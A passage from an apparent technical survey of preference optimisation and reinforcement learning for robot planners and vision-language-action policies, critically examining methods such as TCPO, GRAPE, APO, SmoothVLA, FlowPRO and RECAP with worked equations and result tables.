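Over all 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, HomieBot succeeded 30.3 per cent of the time with DPO and 27.7 per cent with fine-tuning alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 28.7 per cent and GPT-4o 13.3 per cent without training on these tasks, whereas HomieBot had trained on 90 of them. On the ten held-out tasks, DPO lowered success from 20.0 to 16.7 per cent, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it harms generalisation. But that is only one fewer success in 30 attempts, which could be chance, as could the gain of about nine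 successes in 270 attempts on the training tasks. The average share of required steps completed on the held-out tasks also fell, from 51.2 to 43.4 per cent, which is slightly better evidence of harm.

When models without this training failed, their most common error was to name a target that was not in the scene or that the controller could not recognise. This is the planning equivalent of hallucination, and fine-tuning greatly reduced it.

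A step can fail even when the plan is good, however. The controller succeeded in only 22 per cent of its attempts to pick things up. A program that automatically built pairs from such runs could reject a correct "pick up the mug" step because the arm missed.

### Does better reasoning lead to better action?

Most planners write out their reasoning before they name an action. In *TCPO*, Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that training should concentrate on this reasoning, since the action follows from it. They tested the idea with a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model in ALFWorld, a simulated household with six kinds of task. The prompt includes a text description of the scene and a list of allowed actions, so the model depends less on vision than a real robot would.

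TCPO compares two outputs from the same point in a task. A score gives up to 50 points for success, subtracts one for an action that is not on the list, and takes later results into account. The loss resembles DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,p_w\,s_w-p_l\,s_l\,]\big)$$

Here $s$ is roughly the DPO log-ratio for the reasoning text, $p$ is the probability of the action given that reasoning, and $w$ and $l$ mark the better and worse outputs. Reasoning that leads to its action with probability 0.95 counts almost fully, while reasoning followed by an action with probability 0.3 counts for less than a third. A second term keeps the probability of each action, given the reasoning, close to its value in the starting model, so the planner has to change its reasoning text in order to change its actions.

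TCPO succeeded in 26.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 22.1 for D3PO, another preference method, 20.0 for PPO and 18.8 for ordinary DPO. The main results do not separate unseen rooms from familiar ones. Rates for single kinds of task, such as 5.9 per cent (1 in 17) and 28.6 per cent (2 in 7), suggest that there were few attempts. On a set of card games, TCPO scored 42.9 per cent. The paper reports 42.7 for PPO in one comparison and 32.8 in another.

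The PPO baseline follows *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024), in which a VLM writes its reasoning and a text action, a program carries out the action, and PPO trains the VLM on the task reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *GTR* that this kind of training can lead to what they call thought collapse. In a card game where the player has to make 24, the model's reasoning lost its variety and became wrong. At two points in training, the model proposed adding "10" to the formula whatever the state of the game. Its actions got worse along with its reasoning, so Wei and colleagues also guided the reasoning during training.

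Reasoning and action do not always go together. When Jiao and colleagues trained without the term that ties actions to reasoning, the model often wrote plausible reasoning and then chose an unrelated, invalid action. Including the term raised success from 23.0 to 26.7 per cent, so a closer link between reasoning and action appears to help.

This does not mean the reasoning became more accurate, because TCPO ranks reasoning only by the score of the action that followed. A planner that wrongly describes the kitchen but happens to choose a useful action still earns a high score. A stronger test would edit the reasoning, for instance to state that the cabinet is already open, and check whether the action changes.

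InteractiveCoT also trains a planner's reasoning in ALFWorld. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, it uses ordinary DPO on pairs that an agent collects and ranks with predefined scores. The survey reports that it improves task success but gives no figures.

A planner can also learn to recognise better plans without becoming much more useful. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to set goals for a separate agent in Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They built two million preference pairs from recorded games. The rejected goals included ones from an earlier or later moment and ones with the wrong priorities.

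After ordinary DPO, the planner identified the preferred goals in nearly every pair. Yet the agent scored 31.9 in the game, slightly below the 32.1 it scored when the planner had only been fine-tuned. With neither fine-tuning nor DPO, it scored 26.7. Qi and colleagues suspect that many of the rejected goals were too easy to spot. Their method, which gives difficult pairs more weight and limits drift at each token, scored 34.9. The game generates new worlds, but they did not test the planner in a different game. EMMOE's altered steps may have the same weakness, because a planner can learn to reject actions outside the allowed list without understanding the room.

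### Checking plans without running them

Some researchers score plans with fixed rules instead of running a simulator. *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning* (2025) first fine-tunes a VLM on examples from a stronger model, then applies GRPO with a rule-based reward for the quality of several steps. According to a later version, *Reinforced Reasoning for Interactive Multi-step Embodied Planning*, computing the reward offline avoids resource-intensive interaction during training.

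*Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) divides the problem into four skills: perceiving objects, planning, understanding actions and recognising whether the goal has been met. Each training example tests one skill, and rules check details such as an object's position or the order of actions. The dataset contains about 10,000 examples from ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks. These examples were chosen because the model was uncertain about them.

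Such rules can detect the mistake with the mug only if they or the reference plan specify that a gripper already holding something cannot open a door. A simulator would reveal the problem even if no one had anticipated it.

### A second model that checks each subgoal

Several systems from 2026 use a second VLM to judge progress during an attempt. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called VLLR, which uses language in the reward rather than in the policy's plan. The policy chooses among 20 commands, such as turning the base or moving the arm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a structured description of the house and splits the task into subgoals. Amazon's VLM Nova Pro then compares the latest camera images with the subgoals and estimates overall progress from 0 to 1. The policy receives a reward whenever the estimate exceeds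 its previous maximum.

Querying a VLM at every step is slow, so VLLR uses Nova Pro only for the first 200,000 of 20 to 50 million steps, to prepare PPO's value model. After that, the reward consists of final success and a small bonus for confident action choices. The table gives success rates on CHORES, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, in houses not used for training.

| Task | Imitation only | PPO with final success | With Nova Pro added | With confidence bonus added | With both |
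|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 14.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Find something with a given use, such as sitting | – | 79.7% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

The paper's headline result is a 56-point gain for the full method over imitation on the first task. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final success accounts for 51 of those points. A simple success signal can therefore work well over a long task if the starting policy sometimes succeeds.

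Nova Pro's estimates added nine points on the third task, which the starting policy had never seen. But the confidence bonus alone did slightly better, and adding the estimates to that bonus gained less than half a point. The estimates improved efficiency more clearly. On the first task, a success measure that penalises unnecessary steps rose from 54.7 to 63.8 with Nova Pro alone.

A checker also needs a record of earlier steps. A picture of a closed fridge does not show whether the robot has already looked inside for bananas. *RM-VLM* (2026) tested this with a simple task, reaching a triangle and then a circle. When a VLM judged shuffled frames without a record of the first subgoal, its progress estimates correlated at 0.54 with the true order. Splitting the task where the agent reached the triangle raised the correlation to 0.99.

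*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps an explicit record of the current step. It trains simulated robot arms, but its method of checking steps is also relevant to household planners. GPT-5.5 divides a task into steps and writes a reward function for each. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B uses camera images to decide whether the current step is complete. The policy receives a bonus and moves on to the next reward function only after the step is judged complete.

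Policies trained from scratch with RoboStep's rewards succeeded in 49.0 per cent of attempts over 75 tasks, compared with 8.8 per cent for those given only a final reward. Policies trained with the best of five models that estimate overall progress succeeded in 11.8 per cent. That comparison favours RoboStep, because its reward functions use exact positions from the simulator, while the other models estimate progress from images. A bonus for each completed step, without a reward for getting closer, also gave only 11.8 per cent. Even the next subgoal can be too far away for a policy with no initial skills to reach by chance.

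The tests used the same tasks as training. Zhang and colleagues also moved policies from simulated copies of four real scenes to the scenes themselves. The average success rate in the real scenes was 25.0 per cent when the policy received the current step number and 16.7 per cent when it did not.

### When the checker is wrong

A single wrong progress estimate can distort VLLR's reward for a whole attempt. Suppose Nova Pro briefly mistakes another object for the target, and its progress estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The policy gains 0.8 in reward without making progress, and real progress then earns no reward until the estimate exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues remove such peaks by comparing each estimate with the median of its neighbours. This works for brief errors, but if the VLM misidentifies the object for as long as it is in view, the neighbouring estimates are also wrong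 and the filter keeps them.

The kind of error the checker makes also matters. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added errors to a checker with which the robot otherwise succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time. When the checker rejected 30 per cent of completed steps, success fell to 66.0 per cent. When it accepted 30 per cent of unfinished steps, success fell to 21.8 per cent. After a false rejection, the robot can stay on the same step until the next check. A false acceptance gives the robot an undeserved bonus and starts the next step too early. For example, if the checker accepts "cabinet open" while the door is shut, the robot goes to fetch the mug and leaves the cabinet closed.

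More frequent checks can make this worse. If errors are independent, a checker that wrongly accepts an unfinished step 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 checks. A checker that wrongly rejects a completed step 30 per cent of the time has only a 2.7 per cent chance of doing so three times in a row. On one of RoboStep's benchmarks, the success rate was 12.7 per cent when checking every 16 time steps and 31.4 per cent when checking every 128. The effect was smaller or almost absent on the other two benchmarks.

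*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reduces the number of checks by calling its VLM only for attempts that resemble an expert's. In these attempts, the robot's movements look right, and a small difference in an object's position or state decides whether the task succeeded.

Another safeguard is to let the checker set the recorded step number back to an earlier step. In RoboStep's recovery tests, the researchers undid completed steps during an attempt, which had never happened in training. A policy that kept its old step number finished 1.5 per cent of these tasks. When the VLM compared the scene with a reference image and corrected the number, the same policy finished 76.0 per cent, almost as many as with a perfect checker.

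## Preference learning on robot actions and trajectories: GRAPE, APO and SmoothVLA

A preference pair for a planner compares two short texts, such as "put the mug down" and "open the cabinet". A VLA instead outputs small arm movements many times a second, and few people could say which of two such movements was better. People can easily tell which of two whole attempts went better, so researchers began by applying DPO to whole attempts.

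### One loss for a whole attempt

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, introduced this approach as trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). They used OpenVLA, whose action tokens give every action a probability. For an attempt $\zeta$ with observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, the log-ratio from DPO becomes a sum over all $T$ actions:

$$s_\theta(\zeta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q)}$$

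where $q$ is the instruction. The probability of an attempt also depends on how the room responds to each action, but that part is the same for both policies and cancels. Given a better attempt $\zeta_w$ and a worse one $\zeta_l$ from the same starting state, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(\zeta_w)-s_\theta(\zeta_l)\,]\big)$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has raised the sum for the better attempt to +2 and lowered the sum for the worse one to −3. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1\times5)=-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when both sums were zero.

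The loss weights every action in an attempt equally. At this point, it raises the log-probability of every action in the better attempt with a strength of 0.038 (0.1 × 0.38) and lowers that of every action in the worse attempt with the same strength. If the robot in the worse attempt grasps a grape neatly but drops it beside the bowl, TPO penalises the grasp as much as the drop.

The successful attempt offsets some of this damage. If both attempts began with nearly the same reach and grasp, the upward and downward pushes on those movements roughly cancel. But once the attempts diverge, a good movement in the failed one is still pushed down, because the successful one has no matching movement to offset it.

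Long attempts also weaken the signal. If each attempt has 100 actions and every action has shifted by only 0.05 in the right direction, the sums are +5 and −5, and the push on each action has fallen from 0.050 to 0.027.

### How GRAPE ranks attempts

Human rankings of robot attempts are slow to collect, so GRAPE produces them automatically. A VLM splits the task into stages, such as grasping the grape, moving it to the bowl and dropping it. Vision models locate keypoints, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl. GPT-4o then writes a cost function for each stage, for example the distance between the gripper and the grape. The stage costs $C_i$ combine into one score, which is part of the total used for ranking:

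$$R_{\text{stage}}=\prod_i e^{-C_i},\qquad R=0.01\,\log\pi(\zeta)+0.01\,R_{\text{stage}}+2\,I_{\text{success}}$$

Here $\log\pi(\zeta)$ is the policy's log-probability for the attempt, and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise. The robot tries each task five times, and the attempts with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair.

Zhang and colleagues say that these weights make the three terms contribute comparably, but the formula does not support this. In all the sample code, costs are zero or more, so $R_{\text{stage}}$ cannot exceed 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the total, compared with 2 for success. But a difference of 200 in the policy's own log-probability between two attempts is enough to cancel a success, and longer attempts tend to have lower log-probabilities.

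Some of the generated costs are also crude. In the sample code for dropping the grape, the cost is the distance from the gripper to the bowl, so an empty gripper over the bowl gets a perfect score for that stage.

The method still worked well in the team's tests:

| Training of OpenVLA | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 29.5% | 32.3% |
| DPO on single steps | 33.7% | 39.3% |
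| GRAPE | 43.1% | 50.3% |

In real-arm tests of 30 tasks with ten attempts at each, GRAPE raised the number of successes from 97 to 151 out of 300. The abstract gives larger figures because it reports relative gains. Its 51.79 per cent improvement on familiar tasks matches the average of the relative gains in simulation (from 28 to 43 per cent) and on the real arm (from 45 to 67.5 per cent).

Training on pairs of a random success and a random failure gave a 34.6 per cent success rate in simulation, so the finer ranking accounts for most of GRAPE's improvement. Removing the stage score lowered the success rate to 36.8 per cent. That is a large drop for a term that should only break ties, which suggests that the software scales the score differently from the published formula. Repeating the whole procedure twice more added less than two percentage points.

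Changing the cost functions changes the behaviour the robot learns. A version that penalised collisions lowered the collision rate from 53.3 to 29.8 per cent on the real arm and from 66.5 to 46.0 per cent in simulation. Its success rate in simulation was 37.0 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the version trained for task completion. When the cost functions favoured short paths, attempts on the real arm took fewer steps, but the collision rate rose to 58.5 per cent.

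### Takeovers as good and bad labels

A real robot that has knocked over a cup cannot return to exactly the same state and try a different movement, as it could in a simulator. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled single actions as good or bad instead of comparing paired attempts. The published version, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*, calls the method Action Preference Optimization (APO).

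In APO, a person watches the robot work and takes over when it gets into trouble. APO labels the last ten actions before the takeover as bad, and the person's corrections and the robot's other actions as good. Each training batch is half expert demonstrations, a quarter human corrections and a quarter failed actions.

The loss comes from Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only one label per output. Let $r$ be the log-ratio of an action under the current policy and the reference. Training maximises

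$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0)&\text{for a good action}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r)&\text{for a bad action}\end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference, and the two $\lambda$ weights set the importance of each example.

The ten-action rule limits GRAPE's problem of penalising good steps to a short window, but it mislabels actions when the operator reacts late. Xia and colleagues recorded their real demonstrations at 20 actions per second. At that rate, ten actions last half a second. If the operator needs two seconds to notice a slipping grip, the actions that caused it count as good and the harmless ones just before the takeover count as bad. To avoid one such error, the team ignores the gripper's part of a bad action, because the gripper is often correctly open or closed even when the arm is in the wrong place.

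### Equal probabilities, unequal movements

A loss that depends only on the probability of the correct token ignores how far off the wrong tokens are, which is a problem for action tokens but not for words. Suppose the right movement is 40 millimetres, and OpenVLA gives some probability to a token for 41 millimetres and some to a token for 90. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from 41 to 40 reduces the average error by 0.1 millimetres, while moving the same amount from 90 to 40 reduces it by 5 millimetres, but the loss treats both changes alike.

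APO therefore converts the policy's prediction for each example back into a movement and measures its distance $l_i$ from the recorded one. It then sets the weights from each example's share of the total error in the batch:

$$w_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j},\qquad \lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

The table shows the effect on a batch of four examples, with both $\beta$ values set to 5 for illustration.

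| Recorded action | Policy's current prediction | Share of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far from it | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Good | Close to it | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bad | Close to it | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Bad | Far from it | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Training focuses on good actions the policy has not yet learned and bad ones it would still repeat. This only partly solves the problem, because the loss for each example still acts on token probabilities.

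Xia and colleagues tested APO with OpenVLA on simulated tasks such as making coffee and stacking blocks. For the first column of results, they used four tasks and trained on 50 attempts containing takeovers for each. For the other two columns, they changed the position, background or texture in three tasks, trained on 20 attempts from each changed scene plus 20 original demonstrations, and tested on both the original and changed scenes.

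| Method | Four tasks | Changed scenes | Original scenes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Imitating the data (DAgger) | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| TPO | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| APO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% |

DPO did worst on the four tasks and in the changed scenes, but its rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added, so it never learned from a real failure. Imitation learning made the policy forget its original tasks, while APO improved its performance on them.

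The benefit of the reweighting is less certain. KTO's four task scores average 44.5, though the paper reports 43.5, so APO leads by 3.5 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from the coffee task, where APO scored 60 per cent and KTO 48. The two methods scored the same on two of the other three tasks.

APO raised a real arm's success at fitting a square piece onto a stick from 65 to 85 per cent after 20 attempts with takeovers, while TPO raised it to 75. With the stick in new positions, APO raised success from 25 to 55 per cent and TPO raised it to 40. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so APO's lead over TPO in the first comparison is only two successes. APO also improved π0-FAST, another VLA that predicts action tokens. Xia and colleagues did not test it on policies that produce continuous movements.

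### Smooth movement as a reward

*SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates part of the reward from the motion itself, using jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk is high when an arm shakes or repeatedly changes direction.

They found that reinforcement learning had made OpenVLA's movements rougher. Average jerk on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, was 0.374 m/s³ after fine-tuning and 0.402 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. SmoothVLA trains OpenVLA with GRPO and the reward

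$$R=I_{\text{success}}\,(1-0.2\times\text{average jerk})$$

Because the two parts are multiplied, a robot gets no reward for staying still. A successful attempt gets a reward of 0.93 with a jerk of 0.35 and 0.91 with a jerk of 0.45, while a failed attempt gets 0.

The small difference between 0.93 and 0.91 matters more as the policy improves and more attempts in each GRPO group succeed:

| Rewards of four attempts | Advantages |
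|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.91, 0, 0 | 1.02, 0.98, −1.00, −1.00 |
| 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Smoothness hardly affects the advantages in the first group, but it determines them entirely in the second, where every attempt succeeds. The policy would learn nothing from the second group if the reward depended only on success. With SmoothVLA, it keeps learning, but it also learns to avoid two ways of completing the task.

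SmoothVLA lowered jerk by 13.8 per cent compared with success-only reinforcement learning. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, it raised success only slightly in the standard setting but by much more when the testers changed the scene or the instruction:

| Test condition | Success-only reward | With smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Different lighting | 15.4% | 16.1% |
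| Different background | 48.8% | 61.2% |
| Different layout | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Li and colleagues explain that jerky movement can exceed what motors can deliver and disturb cameras and other sensors. That argument is stronger for real robots than for LIBERO, where all of these tests took place. Rewarding smoothness raised the average over the five conditions from 48.2 to 54.1 per cent, whereas adding random noise to the reward instead lowered it to 46.5. The gain therefore seems to come from the smoothness signal itself, and not just from having an extra term that lets GRPO learn from groups of successes. Smoothness perhaps helps by keeping the arm close to the movements in its demonstrations.

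A policy could also lower its jerk just by slowing down, since following the same path at half the speed divides jerk by eight. The reported results cover jerk and success but not completion times, so they do not rule this out.

### Policies without a usable probability

TPO, APO and SmoothVLA rely on the probabilities that OpenVLA gives to action tokens. Flow-matching and diffusion policies, which turn noise into movements, do not supply these probabilities. A diffusion policy can reach the same movement along many noisy paths, so the movement's probability is an integral over all of them. For a flow-matching policy, calculating the probability requires tracking how the network stretches and squeezes the space of possible movements at every step. A single prediction for a two-armed robot can contain 1,000 numbers, so this takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

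One common substitute is the error that flow matching already minimises. For an action $A$, noise $\eta$ and their mixture $A^t$, the network $v_\theta$ tries to predict the direction $\eta-A$ from the observations $o$. Its average squared error is

$$\ell_\theta(A)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\big\|v_\theta(A^t,t,o)-(\eta-A)\big\|^2$$

If this error has fallen since training began, the policy has probably become more likely to produce $A$. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) both use the change in error for reinforcement learning. The simpler version replaces the ratio of new to old probabilities with $e^{\ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_\theta}$. *Achieve What You Imagined* notes that this number indicates how the policy has changed but is not the exact ratio.

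### Why plain DPO fails with this substitute

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, used the same error for preference learning. Their replacement for the DPO log-ratio, including its coefficient, is

$$r_\theta(A)=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)-\ell_\theta(A)\big)$$

Putting this into the ordinary DPO loss almost destroyed the policy, because DPO can widen the gap between two outputs while making both less likely. This is the same flaw that mDPO's third term corrects in image models. Here, the network's prediction error can grow without limit. In the experiment, $r_\theta$ for the good actions fell to around −100 while the gap stayed positive, so the robot's movements resembled neither the good actions nor the bad ones.

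FlowPRO adds a penalty for each action of the pair:

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(A))+\log\sigma(-r_\theta(A))\big]$$

The penalty is smallest when $r_\theta$ is zero and grows in both directions. If the good action stands at −100 and the bad one at −103, the DPO loss is only 0.05, but the two penalties add about 101. The full method also includes ordinary imitation of the good actions. Wu and colleagues compared the parts on a real packing task after one round of training:

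| Training loss | Familiar starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and penalty | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

Adding DPO to imitation without the penalty made the robot perform slightly worse, but with the penalty, the bad examples improved its performance a great deal, especially from new positions.

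FlowPRO also partly addresses the problem of irreversible actions. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator rewinds the arm to a point just before it. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so that the operator can put the objects back. The operator then demonstrates the right movement, so the failed and corrected movements start from the same state. This method only works if the objects can be restored, as with a misplaced pen cap but not a broken glass.

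The failed and corrected movements soon diverge, so Wu and colleagues calculate a smooth curve from each later point on the failed path to the corrected path. The curve serves as the preferred alternative, which gives each point its own preference pair. After three rounds on four two-armed tasks, FlowPRO succeeded in 92 to 99 per cent of attempts, three to seven percentage points more than TPO in every comparison.

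GRAPE had found the opposite, with training on whole attempts working better than training on single steps. The quality of the step-level pairs may explain the difference. FlowPRO builds its pairs from a person's corrections of actual mistakes, while APO's DPO test used artificial pairs with noisy actions, from which the model learned little.

### Giving each denoising step a probability

The other main substitute breaks the generation of a movement into smaller decisions. A diffusion policy starts with noise and removes some of it at each step. Each step's result follows a Gaussian distribution around the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) uses this approach, known as DPPO, to train a humanoid robot's planner with PPO. Flow matching normally has no randomness after the initial noise,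 so *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) adds noise at each step to get a Gaussian distribution there too.

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, apply DPO to diffusion policies in this way. For an action produced in $K$ steps, from pure noise $a^K$ to the finished movement $a^0$, the log-ratio is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,o)}$$

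This is exact for the recorded path but not for the finished movement, which other paths could also produce. When people compare whole attempts, RoDiF assumes that each action in the preferred attempt is probably better than the action at the same time step in the other. That assumption is doubtful once the robot's position differs between the two attempts.

RoDiF's main contribution is its handling of wrong labels. In ordinary DPO, a single mislabelled comparison can produce a very large loss. RoDiF gives each comparison a score between 0 and 1 and requires only that the scores add up to a chosen share of the maximum total, so a wrong label can change the sum by at most 1. In a simulated task where the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the share of attempts on the preferred left side rose from 20 to 88 per cent. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, it still reached 84 per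 cent. But for this task the researchers adjusted the required share to the error rate, which they knew here but would not know in practice.

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) less directly learns a reward function from human preferences, then uses it to train the diffusion policy with reinforcement learning. Splitting denoising into steps creates another credit assignment problem, because most methods give equal credit to every step behind a movement. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function to evaluate partly denoised actions, and reports better final performance on four groups of robot tasks.

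Step probabilities suit movements that the policy generated, because the software can record the denoising path. A person's correction has no such path, so a method that learns from corrections must either construct one or use a substitute such as FlowPRO's prediction error.

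## Learning from robot trials and human corrections: RECAP

APO and FlowPRO focus on the moments when an operator corrects a robot. Most attempts contain no correction, but they still show which movements work. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, trains a VLA on demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's unassisted attempts together. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train a flow-matching VLA of the same name to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

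### Why copying people is not enough

A policy that only imitates demonstrations can at best match the people who gave them. If they worked slowly, so will the robot.

Small errors also compound, as they do in long page transcriptions. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), a gripper slightly in the wrong place puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. Suppose an espresso robot grips the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle in 5 per cent of attempts. If it fails to insert the basket 40 per cent of the time after a bad grip and 2 per cent of the time after a good one, bad grips account for about half of the failed insertions.

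The robot's own attempts contain these situations, but copying those attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes. An older remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it gets into, and the policy trains on the enlarged dataset. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, the expert supplies these actions by taking over, as in APO.

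Takeovers work best against obvious mistakes. The operator has to notice the problem in time, and the switch of control disrupts the movement. A robot that is only slightly slow is also hard to correct. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections for their T-shirt task because the robot was nearly as fast as the expert.

### Scoring every movement

Before RECAP starts on a particular task, the VLA trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then on demonstrations of the task itself. Each round of RECAP then has five steps:

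1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, in some cases with an operator ready to take over.
2. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure.
3. A value model learns to predict the time remaining until success.
4. A program uses changes in that prediction to calculate an advantage for each movement.
5. The policy trains on all the data collected so far, with a text label that marks each movement as good or bad.

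The reward at step $t$ of an attempt that lasts $T$ steps is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\-C_{\text{fail}}&\text{if } t=T \text{ and it failed}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. For a successful attempt, the total reward still to come is minus the number of steps left. RECAP divides it by the length of the longest attempt at the task, so that values run from −1 to 0, with 0 for a finished task.

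The value model is a VLM with 670 million parameters, much smaller than the policy. It divides the range of values into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The probability-weighted average of the bins is the value $V(o)$ of the situation $o$. Bins suit situations with very different possible outcomes. For example, if a loosely seated portafilter leads to success (a value of −0.30) in 80 per cent of cases and to failure (−1) in the rest, the average is −0.44.

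The value model trains on what happened in each recorded attempt, so its predictions reflect the mix of people and earlier policies in the data, not the newest policy. Amin and colleagues accept this because the approach is simple and reliable.

To calculate the advantage of a movement, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, about a second:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49}r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

For example, suppose the longest attempt at a task lasts 1,000 steps, so that 50 steps cost 0.05, and the value starts at −0.60.

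| Value 50 steps later | Change in value | Cost of the steps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | +0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| −0.55 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.65 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

In the first row, one second of movement brought the robot two seconds closer to success. In the second, the robot progressed at the expected pace. In the third, it ended up further from success.

This addresses the credit assignment problem that GRAPE did not solve, as PPO's value model did in the mug example. A badly angled grip lowers the value immediately, while the good movements in the same attempt keep their positive advantages. This works only if the cameras show the bad angle and the data contain enough similar grips.

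### Telling the policy which movements were good

RECAP turns each advantage into one of two text labels, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the movements in the robot's attempts counted as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 per cent, so a negative label there often marks an ordinary movement rather than a mistake.

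The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, including the failures, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is running, the label is always set to "positive". The value model is not used then, so it does not slow the robot down.

Conditioning on the label changes the policy in a way that Bayes' rule describes:

$$\pi(a\mid o,\text{positive})=\pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{p(\text{positive}\mid a,o)}{p(\text{positive}\mid o)}$$

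Suppose the robot uses a straight grip in 40 per cent of its attempts and an angled grip in the other 60 per cent. 80 per cent of straight grips and 20 per cent of angled grips receive the positive label. When conditioned on the positive label, the policy produces the straight grip with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73 per cent.

RECAP is practical for flow-matching policies because training doesn't require calculating the probability of a movement. It can use the ordinary flow-matching loss, with the label marking whether each action was better than expected.

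A stronger version raises the fraction in the formula to a power $\beta$ above 1. With $\beta=2$, the straight grip in the example would reach 91 per cent. RECAP makes this possible by leaving out the label in 30 per cent of training examples, so the same network also learns how the data look without it. High values of $\beta$ can produce overly aggressive movements, and Amin and colleagues used $\beta=1$ by default.

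Whatever power is used, the formula cannot favour a grip that never appears in the data, so new solutions have to come from random variation in the robot's movements or from an operator.

### Why takeovers always count as good

Every movement an operator makes during a takeover gets the positive label, whatever its calculated advantage. This follows DAgger, which treats the operator's actions as expert behaviour. Without this rule, the threshold would mark many useful but slow corrections as negative, and the policy would learn to avoid the actions that recover from a bad situation.

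The 2025 paper calls the rule reasonable if experts always make good corrections. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), *π∗0.6*, acknowledge that experts do not always do so. An operator might stop for a second to work out what has gone wrong. In the example above, the value would stay at −0.60 as time passed, giving an advantage of −0.05, but the policy would still learn the pause as a positive action.

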